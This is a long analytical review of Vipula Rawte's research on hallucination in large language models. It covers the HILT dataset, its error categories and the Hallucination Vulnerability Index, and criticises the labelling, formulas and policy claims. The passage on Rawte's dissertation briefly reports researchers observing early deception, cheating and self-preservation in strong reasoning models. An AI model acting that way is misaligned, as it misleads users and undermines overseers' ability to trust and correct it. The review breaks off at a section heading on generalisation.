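# Vipula Rawte on hallucination, trust and misinformation: the claims and how they have been received

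## What Rawte claims about hallucination, trust and regulation

Vipula Rawte is a computer scientist who studies hallucination in artificial intelligence, which is fluent, plausible output from a model that is false or unsupported. Most of the models in question are large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text so that they can continue or answer a prompt, the text a user supplies. An LLM builds its reply from patterns in its training text, and a sentence can fit those patterns well without being true. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt about the engineering of the Eiffel Tower. In the model's reply, the tower opened in 1889 for the centenary of a "European Civil War", but the centenary was of the French Revolution. The reply had the right year and designer,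 which makes the error easy to miss.

Rawte studied at the University of Mumbai and then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, doing research there on financial text such as long company filings. Rawte then did a doctorate under Amit Sheth at the University of South Carolina, with a 2025 dissertation on hallucination. Rawte wrote the dissertation alone, but Sheth and Amitava Das co-authored every other text discussed here, so most of the claims attributed to Rawte are shared with co-authors.

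Three of those claims concern society as well as engineering: that hallucination undermines trust in AI and stands in the way of responsible AI, that it adds to misinformation, and that models should be ranked by how prone they are to it so that policymakers can judge their risks. The wording varies a good deal from text to text, and much of it is milder than this summary.

### Trust and responsible AI

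The earliest and mildest version of these claims appears in *A Survey of Hallucination in "Large" Foundation Models*, where Rawte, Sheth and Das (2023) review research on models that produce text, images, video and audio. They say it is crucial to deal with hallucination where accuracy matters most, such as in journalism, healthcare and law. They report that researchers are working to "improve the reliability and trustworthiness of these models". They mention trust itself when discussing machine translation, noting that invented translations raise "trust and safety issues" once a system is in use.

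This is weaker than saying that hallucination undermines trust. Trustworthiness is how far a system's output deserves belief, while trust is an attitude of the people who use it. A user who believes a false answer, for example, trusts the system too much. Someone can therefore accept everything in the survey without having a view on whether public trust in AI is falling.

In the October 2023 paper, published at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, Rawte and seven co-authors apply "trustworthiness" to individual sentences. Their program sends the original prompt to Google and keeps the 20 sentences from the results that are most similar to it. A second model then judges whether those sentences support each statement in the generated text, refute it or leave it open. Statements that appear refuted or unsupported go to a human for review, so trust in this sense depends on editorial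 checking rather than public opinion. The check flagged about 26 per cent of sentences.

By 2025 the wording had become stronger. In *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025) call the rise of hallucination "perhaps the most significant impediment to the advancement of responsible AI". They collected 2,000 samples from eight models that describe images, sorted the errors into eight kinds and proposed an index for ranking the models. Counts of wrong captions can show how often a model errs, but not that hallucination is a bigger obstacle than, say, deliberate misuse or secrecy about training data, because the counts don't cover either. Any quotation should keep the "perhaps". In the abstract of the dissertation, from the same spring, Rawte makes no comparison and writes only of "a critical obstacle" as industries adopt these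 systems.

### Misinformation

Rawte and colleagues link hallucination to misinformation most explicitly in the opening of their October 2023 paper. They start from an open letter of March 2023, in which thousands of researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training systems more sophisticated than OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with "propaganda and untruth". Rawte and colleagues respond that "the majority of these falsehoods are widely recognized as hallucination". They cite earlier work for the definition of hallucination but give no source for "the majority". The claim is doubtful in any case, because people who spread propaganda want it to be believed, and no such intention lies behind a model's mistake about the Eiffel Tower.

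Their experiment is a better argument. They built a dataset, HILT, of 75,000 texts from 15 models, and paid workers to label the sentences for hallucination. Half of the prompts were *New York Times* tweets, which they treat as correct, and half were false headlines from the fact-checking site Politifact. When a model elaborates on a false prompt, they call the result a "silver lining". Given the headline that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were getting married, one model described a Thursday ceremony in California with 50 guests and an ex-husband playing the saxophone.

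Text of that kind could feed misinformation. It would confirm the headline for a user who half believed it, and it would give a ready-made story to a user who wanted fake news. Rawte and co-authors warn about the second case in their remarks on ethics, saying that malicious people might produce fake news that readers cannot tell from human writing. But HILT covers only the generated text. Nobody in the experiment read the wedding story as news, believed it or passed it on, so the data show that models can produce falsehoods but not how far those falsehoods spread.

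Rawte makes the claim more loosely elsewhere. In the survey, Rawte and colleagues list misinformation alongside bias and low-quality content as problems that responsible developers must detect and reduce. Their remedy is curated knowledge, such as databases of checked facts that a program can compare with a model's output. They also foresee ethical guidelines and regulation, though these would govern the use of the curated sources. In the dissertation's abstract, Rawte attributes "substantial challenges concerning misinformation, safety, and ethical issues" to the widespread adoption of generative AI in general. That presumably includes hallucination, but it also includes what people do with these systems deliberately.

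### A ranking for policymakers

The third and most specific claim also comes from the October 2023 paper. Rawte and colleagues observe that LLMs are spreading into many uses and that the United States and the European Union have begun to draft rules for AI. They argue that governments therefore need to know which models are more prone to hallucination, so that "policymakers can decide the potential risks of certain LLMs". The Hallucination Vulnerability Index (HVI), a score from 0 to 100 that they compute from the HILT labels, is meant to provide this information. In the abstract they say that HVI has "the potential to serve as a rubric in AI-related policy-making". In a list of questions and answers after the main text, they go further and promise a "uniform hallucination score for all the present and future LLMs".

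They develop the policy idea only once, in a comparison with a Stanford University study. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its draft of the EU AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) identified 22 requirements in the draft for providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs. They kept the 12 they could assess from public information and graded ten providers from 0 to 4 on each, for a maximum total of 48. Two of the four researchers scored everything independently, with substantial agreement, and all four then settled the final grades in discussion. Hugging Face/BigScience came first with 36. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored less than a quarter of the maximum.

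Rawte and colleagues call this study commendable but "inherently incomplete". They object that people assigned the grades by hand and would have to do so again whenever the models changed, whereas HVI is "auto-computable". The objection to manual grading is fair, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that their results hold only for June 2023. But HVI was not yet auto-computable when Rawte and colleagues made this claim. A computer could calculate it from labelled text, but the labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with four annotations per sentence. A new model would have needed new texts and new labels. The automatic version, HVI_auto, came in 2024.

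The authors then propose HVI as the "most suitable category" for assessing risk and mitigations, and for "the evaluation of machine-generated content". Both phrases resemble items in the Stanford grading, but those items grade what a provider discloses. For risks and mitigations, Bommasani and colleagues looked at whether a provider reports what it has done about its model's risks, how well the measures work and why some risks remain. A provider that described its safeguards fully would score well even if its model hallucinated constantly, and one that published nothing would score badly even if its model rarely did. HVI would reverse the order of those two providers because it grades the model's text.

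HVI fits better under evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues found that standards for evaluating foundation models were still unsettled, and they urged the EU to specify which dimensions of performance a provider must report. Accuracy is the first they mention. A hallucination score could be one of the reported figures, which would be useful but well short of a rubric for policy.

It also lacks most of the usual parts of a policy proposal. Rawte and colleagues describe HVI as a "comparative spectrum", which ranks 15 models but sets no score at which a model becomes unfit for a hospital or a court. They propose no legal duty on companies to submit a model or publish its score. They offer a public leaderboard that researchers can help to update, but name no body to run the test, hear objections and act on the result. The Stanford authors, by contrast, took their items from duties in a bill and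 asked the EU to give its enforcement agencies the technical staff to apply them, though they were not writing law either and say that their reading of the draft is not genuine statutory interpretation.

### The incidents behind the claims

These texts rely on incidents to show the harm that hallucination does. The incident with the largest figure is an advertisement for Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT, in which the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken those pictures in 2004. Rawte and colleagues, citing Reuters, write that the mistake cost Google $140 billion in market value.

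The figure is wrong. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, the Reuters report of 8 February 2023 that the paper cites, Coulter and Bensinger put the loss to Google's parent company at $100 billion. Besides the chatbot's error, they blamed a company event the same day that had "failed to dazzle" and investors' worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. The corrected loss is still very large, but it reflects how investors saw Google's competitive position. It is little evidence of whether people who watched the advertisement came away with a false belief or trusted chatbots less afterwards.

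In the second incident, a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a filing in a lawsuit against an airline. The filing relied on a precedent that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge considered sanctions. Rawte's dissertation abstract adds a third incident, in which Air Canada faced legal action after its chatbot gave wrong information about discounts for bereavement travel. Rawte also cites the Cambridge Dictionary, which made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called hallucination an "unsolved problem". These last two examples show how well known the problem had become rather than how much damage it does.

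The court filing and the airline chatbot are better evidence than the share price because in each case someone relied on a false output and an identifiable party bore the consequences. They support the survey's concern about settings where accuracy is paramount. They also complicate the first claim, since the lawyer got into trouble by trusting ChatGPT too readily. They offer little support for the second claim, because a false precedent in a court file and bad advice to a traveller are errors that harmed someone but hardly count as misinformation in circulation. A handful of incidents also can't support a ranking of models, which requires knowing how often each one fails.

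### How the view developed

Rawte and co-authors have never treated all hallucination as bad. Their September 2023 survey includes a short section on the opposite view, that a model's inventions can make it a creative partner and suggest combinations of ideas most people would not think of. They write that hallucination becomes a problem when statements are factually inaccurate or violate human, social or cultural norms, especially when someone is relying on the model as an expert. A month later, they accepted that a detail the model invents can give useful background in a summary if it is true. But they still considered hallucination "usually undesirable" in text, and thought the lack of an automatic way to tell invented statements from correct ones made it worse.

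*Tutorial Proposal* (Rawte, Chadha and colleagues, 2024) describes a session for newcomers planned for a conference in Turin in May 2024. The session was to cover how to benchmark, detect and reduce hallucination, and where current methods fall short.

Rawte's 2025 dissertation brings the technical work together and reframes it in terms of deception, which is common among people and now appears in machines. It divides machine deception into intentional and unintended, and classes hallucination as unintended. Although deception ordinarily implies a wish to mislead, Rawte ascribes no such wish to the model and attributes hallucination to the design of the systems, the large store of information in their parameters and their reliance on statistical assumptions. Hallucination still affects a reader as a lie does, by presenting a convincing account that is untrue. Rawte notes that researchers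 have seen early signs of deception, cheating and self-preservation in the strongest reasoning models, but leaves these outside the study, so a regulator worried about models that mislead on purpose would need other sources.

Rawte's work on hallucination has six parts. The first classifies hallucinations and presents HILT. The second measures them with HVI and HVI_auto. The third detects them with Factual Entailment, which was 30 per cent more accurate than the best comparable methods on the FACTOID benchmark. The fourth is a prompting technique, "Sorry, Come Again?", that rephrases prompts and inserts pauses to prevent errors. The fifth, RADIANT, combines retrieving outside evidence with further training of the model. The sixth extends the classification to image captions and to video that models generate from text.

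On regulation, the dissertation's abstract is firmer than the 2023 paper but vaguer. Rawte now writes of "the need for regulatory measures", whereas the 2023 paper, which had eight authors, only offered a tool to people already drafting rules. But the measures are meant to deal with the effects of generative AI in general, and Rawte does not say what they should be. The abstract recommends HVI to future researchers and does not mention policymakers as its users. The idea that a government might rank models by their hallucinations therefore appears in the 2023 paper but not in Rawte's summary of the dissertation, the one work written alone.

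The latest of these texts is again technical. In *LREC 2026 Tutorial*, Rawte, Chadha and colleagues (2026) announced a session for generative AI researchers and professionals, to be held on 12 May 2026 at a conference on language resources. They still call hallucination a "critical challenge", and now include errors in computer code. They warn that models that handle both text and images can worsen the problem by combining invented text with misleading images or video. The tutorial's stated aim is to improve the factual accuracy of model output.

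## Arguments over the categories and the word "hallucination"

Rawte's claims about trust, misinformation and regulation all depend on what counts as a hallucination, which Rawte and colleagues tried to settle in their October 2023 paper. Earlier researchers had mostly studied hallucination within single tasks such as summarization or translation. Rawte and colleagues wanted a scheme that would fit any text a model generates. Their scheme labels each hallucinated sentence by whether the prompt is true, what form the hallucination takes, how severe it is and what kind of detail is wrong.

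### The 2023 scheme

A hallucination is classed as a "factual mirage" if the prompt was true and a "silver lining" if it was false. The source of the prompt determined the category, so annotators did not have to judge it.

Both kinds have an intrinsic and an extrinsic form. Given the prompt "Capital of France", a model answered correctly and added that Paris is also the world fashion capital. Rawte and colleagues class this as an intrinsic factual mirage and the Eiffel Tower reply, with its "European Civil War", as an extrinsic one. When the prompt is false, the form depends on how convincing the story is. Given the false headline that cell phone numbers were about to go public, a model added only that a "Right to Information" policy was the reason, which makes the reply an intrinsic silver lining. The Harris and Musk wedding story is an extrinsic one.

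Rawte and colleagues grade the severity of hallucinations as mild, moderate or alarming. A mild hallucination is superficial, a moderate one introduces fictitious or irrelevant facts, and an alarming one departs radically from the topic. They generally treat wrong numbers and acronyms as mild, and they rate the cell phone story moderate and the wedding alarming.

The last label is one of six categories:

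| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acronym ambiguity | The expansion of an acronym | RLHF, a training method, becomes "Reward-free Learning from Human Feedback" (the R stands for "Reinforcement") |
| Numeric nuisance | A date, age, sum or other number | Twitter lays off roughly 600 people, when the true figure was 200 |
| Generated golem | A person for whom there is no evidence | A rescuer called Hasan Cetin speaks after an earthquake in Turkey |
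| Virtual voice | A quotation for which there is no evidence | Pfizer's chief executive calls a vaccine "a giant leap for humanity" |
| Geographic erratum | A place | The British prime minister visits the Pentagon on a trip to India |
| Time wrap | Events from different periods, run together | President Obama rules out sending troops to the Ukraine war, during Joe Biden's presidency |

### Overlaps and gaps

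*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for errors in AI-written peer reviews, sensibly requires the types in such a list to be distinguishable from one another, similar in breadth and concrete enough for annotators to apply. Rawte's six types are concrete, since anyone can check a claim such as the Pentagon's location with a search engine. But they vary a lot in breadth, from the expansion of an acronym to any number, and they overlap. For example, Hasan Cetin, the fictional person used to illustrate the "generated golem", is also quoted on the joy of finding survivors, so he fits the "virtual voice" type too, which covers quotations from fictional people.

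One of Rawte and colleagues' own examples, a longer version of the Eiffel Tower sentence, contains both a time wrap and a numeric nuisance. In this version, the model also said that construction began a decade before the tower opened, but it actually began in 1887. Annotators could choose only one category per sentence, so one of the two errors would not be counted.

Sentences that fitted none of the six categories went under "miscellaneous". The cell phone story probably belongs there, since it invents an event and a reason for it rather than getting a number, place or person wrong. The paper's table of HILT has no row for miscellaneous sentences, so it is unclear how many there were. In three of the table's four columns, the six categories add up to the printed total. In the fourth, for intrinsic silver linings, the printed total is exactly twice the sum, which looks like a mistake.

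Journalism researchers have since applied the scheme to other models. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM about the American legal fight over TikTok, supplying up to 300 documents, and labelled the 40 replies with Rawte's categories. They chose the scheme because it does more than mark replies true or false. Twelve replies contained hallucinations, and almost all the errors went under "miscellaneous". The tools invented several quotations and got one acronym wrong, but far more often they described a document's intended audience without any basis or presented a senator's opinion as fact. Hagar and colleagues suggest new subtypes for the two more common errors.

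This was a small study with a single annotator, and another annotator might have stretched "virtual voice" to cover the senator. It is still evidence against using one scheme for every task. The categories may depend a good deal on how HILT was made. A model given only a tweet has to invent people, places and quotations to write something like a news story, and invented quotations are the largest category in HILT, at 42,544 sentences. A tool with 300 documents has less need to invent these details.

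The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination is more problematic than the six categories. Rawte and colleagues define hallucination as content that "deviates from the real facts", but most people would consider the remark about Paris and fashion true, and they themselves call the reply correct. It only includes information the user hadn't asked for. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, has a separate "benign" class for information that is missing from the source but supported by general knowledge.

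The paper also uses "extrinsic" in two senses. In the main text, an extrinsic factual mirage is a departure from factual accuracy. In the questions and answers at the end, an extrinsic hallucination is one that nobody can verify from the prompt, which Rawte and colleagues give as the reason it is riskier. By the second definition, the Paris remark is extrinsic, since the words "Capital of France" contain no information about fashion. Nearly everything a model writes in reply to a tweet would also be extrinsic.

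Other authors use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in almost the opposite way. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give the example of a model that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. They call this extrinsic because the addition may be true but isn't in the reference text. If the model names Charles Dickens instead, they call it intrinsic. Both labels would be reversed under the definitions in Rawte's main text.

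Severity has two definitions as well. The main text measures it by how far a sentence strays from the topic, and the instructions for annotators by how much of the sentence is delusional. Rawte and colleagues rate the Eiffel Tower sentence alarming, although its only error is the war. By the annotators' rule, a wrong dose in an otherwise accurate sentence about a drug would be mild. Unsurprisingly, annotators agreed less about severity than about the other labels.

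Rawte and colleagues anticipated some of this. They gave each sentence a single label for simplicity, but list this as a limitation and say they want to explore multiple labels. They also expect new categories as models develop. One candidate was already in the literature, a case in which a model gave French nationality to a "Jung Lee" who did not exist. They would classify that as "generated golem", though they accept that some errors may combine categories. A practical defence, which they don't make, is that an annotator can see that a place is wrong without knowing anything about the model, but can't see what caused the error.

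### Other ways to sort errors

The words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on summaries. In a 2020 paper on faithfulness and factuality, Joshua Maynez and colleagues compared each summary with the document it came from. An intrinsic hallucination misreports the document, and an extrinsic one adds something the document does not support, whether or not it is true. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a source text that lists apples as green, yellow and red. A reply that apples can only be blue is an intrinsic hallucination, and a reply that all apples are delicious is an extrinsic one.

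Rawte and colleagues considered these "two limited classes". They had some reason to, since when a model answers a question without a source document, there is nothing for the answer to be faithful to. But they also cite Maynez and colleagues for their own definition, which does not distinguish faithfulness from factual accuracy. Brunello credits Maynez and colleagues' 2020 paper with distinguishing the two.

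A scheme can also sort errors by cause. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 10,923 prompts and searched large collections of training text for the sources of their false statements. In a Type A error, the training data contained the correct fact. In Type B, it contained a false statement or a true one that the model took out of context. In Type C, it contained neither the correct fact nor a source for the error. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was usually in the data. By contrast, 21 of the 29 software package names that one model invented appeared in the training text, often as something other than a public package.

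This is more useful to a developer than a label such as "geographic erratum", because better training data might fix a Type B error but would do little for Type A. But the types can overlap, since the same collection may contain both the truth about Barack Obama's birthplace and the conspiracy theory about it. The method also requires the training data, which were public for only one of the eight models in the software test. For the others, Ravichander and colleagues searched collections that the developers had probably used. Rawte's annotators could not have done this for HILT.

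In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) go further and separate hallucination from factual error. They define a hallucination as output that conflicts with the input (intrinsic) or the training data (extrinsic). If a model whose training data ends in 2023 said in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, the answer would be false but not a hallucination by this definition. If a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and a user asks where the document places them, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the Games were held there.

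How to classify Rawte's example of a time wrap depends on the principle used. Obama was president when fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine in 2014, so a model could have learned from news of that period that he would not send troops. Ravichander and colleagues would then classify the claim as a Type B error, a fact out of context, while Bang and colleagues might not count it as a hallucination.

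Their distinction is useful to developers, who need to know whether a model misused its information or never had it. It is less useful for Rawte's argument about misinformation. Someone who believes an out-of-date answer has a false belief whatever the training data contained, so it makes sense there to compare the text with the facts, as HILT mostly does.

Researchers disagree about whether statements that nobody can check are hallucinations. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts them all as hallucinations to keep the standard clear, while acknowledging that many people would not. Two of Rawte's categories depend on whether such statements count. Rawte and colleagues treat Hasan Cetin, a rescuer, as invented only because they found no trace of him, and a rescuer of that name could well exist.

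### The lack of an agreed definition

Few of the researchers who mention Rawte's scheme argue with it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe HILT's labels accurately but class them as a "task-specific" taxonomy, meaning one that describes the form an error takes, which is awkward for a scheme meant to fit every task. When they match similar categories across benchmarks, they include none of HILT's. *HACK* (2025), a study of the knowledge models hold when they make errors, instead groups one of Rawte's 2023 papers with schemes that classify errors by the context a model receives. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a study of how warnings affect readers, notes that a definition in one of Rawte's 2023 papers differs from its own, and treats the difference as harmless.

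More broadly, the field has no common definition of hallucination for any scheme to match, and Brunello concludes that it lacks a measurable one. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, groups hallucinations into five recurring types but gives no overall frequencies, because the underlying studies use incompatible definitions, prompts and subjects. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), which describes a competition to detect hallucinations, reports that hallucination was a matter of degree and that people disagreed about which sentences counted. Without an agreed definition, the "uniform hallucination score" that Rawte and colleagues promised is hard to achieve, however well anyone calculates it.

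*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes to solve this by making the choices explicit. It defines a hallucination as an inaccurate picture of some reference world that shows in the output. Under this definition, anyone who claims that a model hallucinated must first specify the reference world, what the model could see of it, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For example, Rawte's two meanings of "extrinsic" use different references, the real world in the main text and the prompt in the questions and answers.

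### The dispute over the word

Rawte and colleagues acknowledge that many experts dislike the term "hallucination". They report that Christopher Manning, a language-processing researcher at Stanford, said in an interview that he would prefer another word, and that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for "confabulation". They keep "hallucination" without giving a reason, though they note that it is widely accepted as a term for "the irrational and uncontrolled behaviors of LLMs".

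That phrase shows what worries the critics. The American psychiatric manual, which Brunello quotes, defines hallucinations as "perception-like experiences that occur without an external stimulus". A language model generating a sentence about Paris perceives nothing. The comparison also fails because a hallucination deceives the person who has it, whereas a chatbot's error deceives the reader. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo objected in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023 that the usage was imprecise and stigmatised people who hallucinate.

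Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, took up similar concerns from medicine and searched fourteen databases for definitions of the term. Some definitions were plain, such as text that the input does not support. But one took the metaphor literally, defining hallucination as a "distortion of perception" in the model.

The arguments for the word "hallucination" are that model errors resemble human hallucinations and that the term is already established. Alansari and Luqman note that people often cannot tell a hallucinated sensation from a real one, and a model's false text likewise seems reasonable and coherent. Brunello traces the usage to machine translation, where it meant fluent output that did not match the source sentence. That definition describes many model errors fairly well without implying that a model has a mind.

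"Confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders, in which patients fill gaps with invented material without meaning to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the term in its 2024 risk profile for generative AI, where it mentions "hallucination" as a colloquial name and notes the objection that such words make machines sound human. "Confabulation" is open to the same objection, since it is a diagnosis borrowed from human patients. The term suits the invented rescuer well, but it suits errors in summaries less well, because the model has been given the facts. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 such errors by the stronger models and found that 83 came from mishandling the supplied text and 17 from adding something to it.

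In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both words because each suggests a system that is trying to tell the truth and failing. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. They call it "hard" when it involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "soft" when it does not. They say ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, which is close to the "unintended deception" of Rawte's dissertation.

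The choice of word matters because, if they are right, a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, without regard for truth, and counting the false ones misses part of the problem. Detection research complicates this argument. Belikova and Rykov review methods that look for signs of error in a model's internal activity, which can reveal mistakes that the text alone does not. Such signals mean that a model's internal activity reflects the difference between true and false to some extent, though this is far from caring about the truth.

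These objections concern the vocabulary of the whole field. In a 2024 audit of 103 publications, Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found no agreement on what "hallucination" means in natural language processing. They also surveyed 171 practitioners and called for explicit definitions. A new word alone would not provide those, since people could use "confabulation" just as loosely.

A different word would not change Rawte's data either, since annotators who marked the Pentagon's move to India as a "confabulation" would have produced the same counts. The choice of word matters more for readers who never see the definitions, including the policymakers whom Rawte and colleagues hoped to reach. "Hallucination" suggests an occasional lapse in an otherwise reliable system, while "bullshit" suggests that everything needs checking. An American official would also find the risk listed as "confabulation"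 in NIST's profile, which defines it more broadly than HILT does and includes output that contradicts the model's earlier statements.

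## Whether the index measures what it claims and applies to other models

The Hallucination Vulnerability Index depends on the labels in HILT and on the formula that turns them into a score.

### The labels in HILT

The models in HILT range from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to GPT-4. Each generated 2,500 texts in response to the tweets and 2,500 in response to the Politifact headlines. Together, the models' texts contain about 492,000 sentences.

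Rawte and colleagues labelled 2,000 samples themselves before hiring crowd workers to label the sentences. They then accepted only workers whose answers in a pilot task matched their own more than 90 per cent of the time. This kept out careless workers, but any systematic mistake in the team's own labels probably carried over to the whole dataset. The labelling page showed the prompt, the generated text and a list of categories. Rawte and colleagues mention no news article or other evidence on the page, so a worker who doubted a quotation presumably had to look it up.

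They report high agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the category of error, kappa was 0.78 on the tweets and 0.88 on the Politifact headlines. For severity, it was 0.75 and 0.62. But according to a footnote, these scores come from three graduate students who labelled a 10 per cent sample. They show that the students could apply the scheme consistently, but they don't measure whether the crowd workers did.

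Annotators can also agree on a label that is wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that raters who compare answers with a reference text can agree closely without measuring factual correctness, and recommends that benchmarks specify whether their labels target factual correctness or consistency with that text. HILT doesn't make clear which it targets, and annotators who followed its definitions could all have marked the remark about Paris and fashion as a hallucination.

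A similar problem appears in an appendix example, where a model was given the false headline that the United States has more working oil rigs than the rest of the world combined. It replied "This is not true" and supplied supporting statistics. The authors present the reply as hallucinated text, and the statistics may well be invented. But the model rejected the false headline, whereas "silver lining" is supposed to describe replies that embellish one.

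The number of hallucinated sentences is probably wrong too. Rawte and colleagues put it at about 129,000, but this includes the doubled total for intrinsic silver linings, 33,168 instead of 16,584. If the figures for the six categories are right, the correct number is 113,052, and the share of sentences with hallucinations falls from 26 to 23 per cent. Rawte and colleagues repeated the higher number in 2024 and 2025.

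In their later work on image captions, Rawte and colleagues report annotator agreement on categories of 0.7846 by one measure and 0.8499 by another. Both figures are identical to those for the HILT tweets, although the captions had different annotators and eight categories instead of six. Someone probably copied the numbers by mistake, in which case the true agreement on captions is unknown.

### The 2023 formula

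With the counts taken as totals for one model, the formula in the October 2023 preprint is:

HVI = 100 / (2 × U) × [ (N − N(EFM)) × (1 − P(EFM) + δ1) + (N − N(ESL)) × (1 − P(ESL) + δ2) ]

U is the number of sentences the model wrote, and N is the number that contain hallucinations. N(EFM) and N(ESL) are the numbers of extrinsic factual mirages and extrinsic silver linings, the serious forms of each kind of hallucination. The paper does not define P(EFM) and P(ESL), which are presumably the shares of all sentences that fall into each group. The damping factors, δ1 and δ2, start at zero and adjust a model's score according to its rank among the others. The printed formula also sums over all the sentences, but because its terms are already totals, this would give scores in the thousands.

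Rawte and colleagues give no worked example, but one is easy to construct. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences and 60 contain hallucinations, of which 10 are extrinsic factual mirages and 10 are extrinsic silver linings. Each half of the bracket is then 50 × 0.9, or 45, and the index is 45. If a second model also has 60 hallucinations, but 30 are extrinsic factual mirages and 30 are extrinsic silver linings, each half is 30 × 0.7, or 21, and the index is 21.

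The second model has the better score, although all of its hallucinations are of the type Rawte and colleagues call riskier. A third model with 60 hallucinations, all as minor as the remark about Paris, would score 60, the worst of the three. The problem remains if P is the share of hallucinated sentences instead of all sentences, since the first two models then score about 42 and 15.

This can't be what the authors intended. They say they left variations in intrinsic hallucination out of the calculation because these are relatively minor, but subtracting the extrinsic errors from the total leaves the intrinsic ones in. The damping factors are unlikely to correct this, since the authors derive them from the initial scores, which already have the problem. In the 2025 paper on image captions, they say that if two models have the same number of hallucinations, the one with more "alarming" ones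 must get the higher score, and the formula there adds errors instead of subtracting them.

The 2023 formula may therefore be a misprint. If the authors calculated the scores with a different formula, their ranking could still be sound, but nobody could reproduce it from the printed formula. If they used the printed one, the ranking favours models whose errors are serious.

### The automatic version

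Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2024) introduced HVI_auto in *FACTOID*, replacing the annotators with a detector called Factual Entailment. The detector builds on textual entailment, the support-or-refute test they had applied to Google results in 2023, but it also marks the conflicting words and classifies the error. In the sentence about Obama and Ukraine, for example, it should mark Obama's name, because a White House press release has Joe Biden's instead.

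To train the detector, the authors expanded HILT into about two million sentence pairs by changing names, places, dates and numbers and having another language model paraphrase the results. In one pair, Hasan Cetin, the rescuer whom a model had apparently invented, became Kader Hairat. A detector can learn from such a pair that two texts name different people, but not whether either person exists. It might therefore raise a false alarm when a model quotes one real rescuer and the news report quotes another.

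The reported figures for the detector's improvement over ordinary entailment methods differ. The 2024 preprint gives 40 per cent in its abstract and 30 per cent in its list of contributions. The version that Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2025) published at a workshop on trustworthy language processing gives 40 per cent, while the dissertation from the same spring gives 30. In the workshop version's results table, ordinary entailment averages 0.32 and the new method averages 0.665, a gain of 34.5 percentage points.

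If those scores are accuracies, the new detector is wrong about a third of the time, which makes it a weak basis for ranking models a point or two apart. That error rate isn't unusually bad for the period. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in their survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* that even a leading checker with GPT-4 and Google search scored only 0.63 out of 1 at identifying false claims, on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms.

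HVI_auto's simpler formula counts the sentences with each type of error, weights each count by a damping factor and divides the sum by the total number of sentences. When every factor is one, the score is the percentage of sentences the detector flags, so the inversion in the 2023 formula does not recur.

The new index also covers less. Rawte and colleagues kept four types of error (people, places, numbers and times) and say they discarded "a few rare categories". One of these, invented quotations, makes up 38 per cent of the hallucinated sentences in HILT by the corrected count. The numbers of sentences they took from HILT match those in the half with true prompts, so the detector seems not to have been trained on replies to false headlines, which matter most for the claim about misinformation.

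The workshop version gives these scores, where a higher number means more hallucination:

| Model | Size as listed (parameters) | HVI_auto |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7 billion | 80 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 78 |
| Dolly | 12 billion | 77 |
| StableLM | 7 billion | 73 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 65 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 55 |
| OPT | 175 billion | 53 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 52 |
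| MPT | 7 billion | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 1.7 trillion | 46 |
| XLNet | 340 million | 45 |
| Alpaca | 65 billion | 44 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 33 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32 |

GPT-4 surprisingly does slightly worse on the index than XLNet, a far smaller model from 2019, and much worse than T5. This may be because weaker models make fewer specific claims. Rawte and colleagues noticed in 2023 that small models such as T5 rarely invented people, quotations or places. The index counts errors but gives no credit for correct information, so vague or empty text scores well.

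A commercial index from the same period ranked the models differently. According to insideHPC's *Hallucination Index Identifies Best LLMs for Most Popular AI Use Cases* (2023), GPT-4 came first at answering questions without supporting documents, with a correctness score of 0.77, while a version of MPT tuned to follow instructions scored 0.40. On HVI_auto, GPT-4 and MPT are only three points apart. These results don't contradict each other, because answering a question is a different task from continuing a headline, but a policymaker who saw only one could badly misjudge the gap between the two models.

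### How far the results generalize
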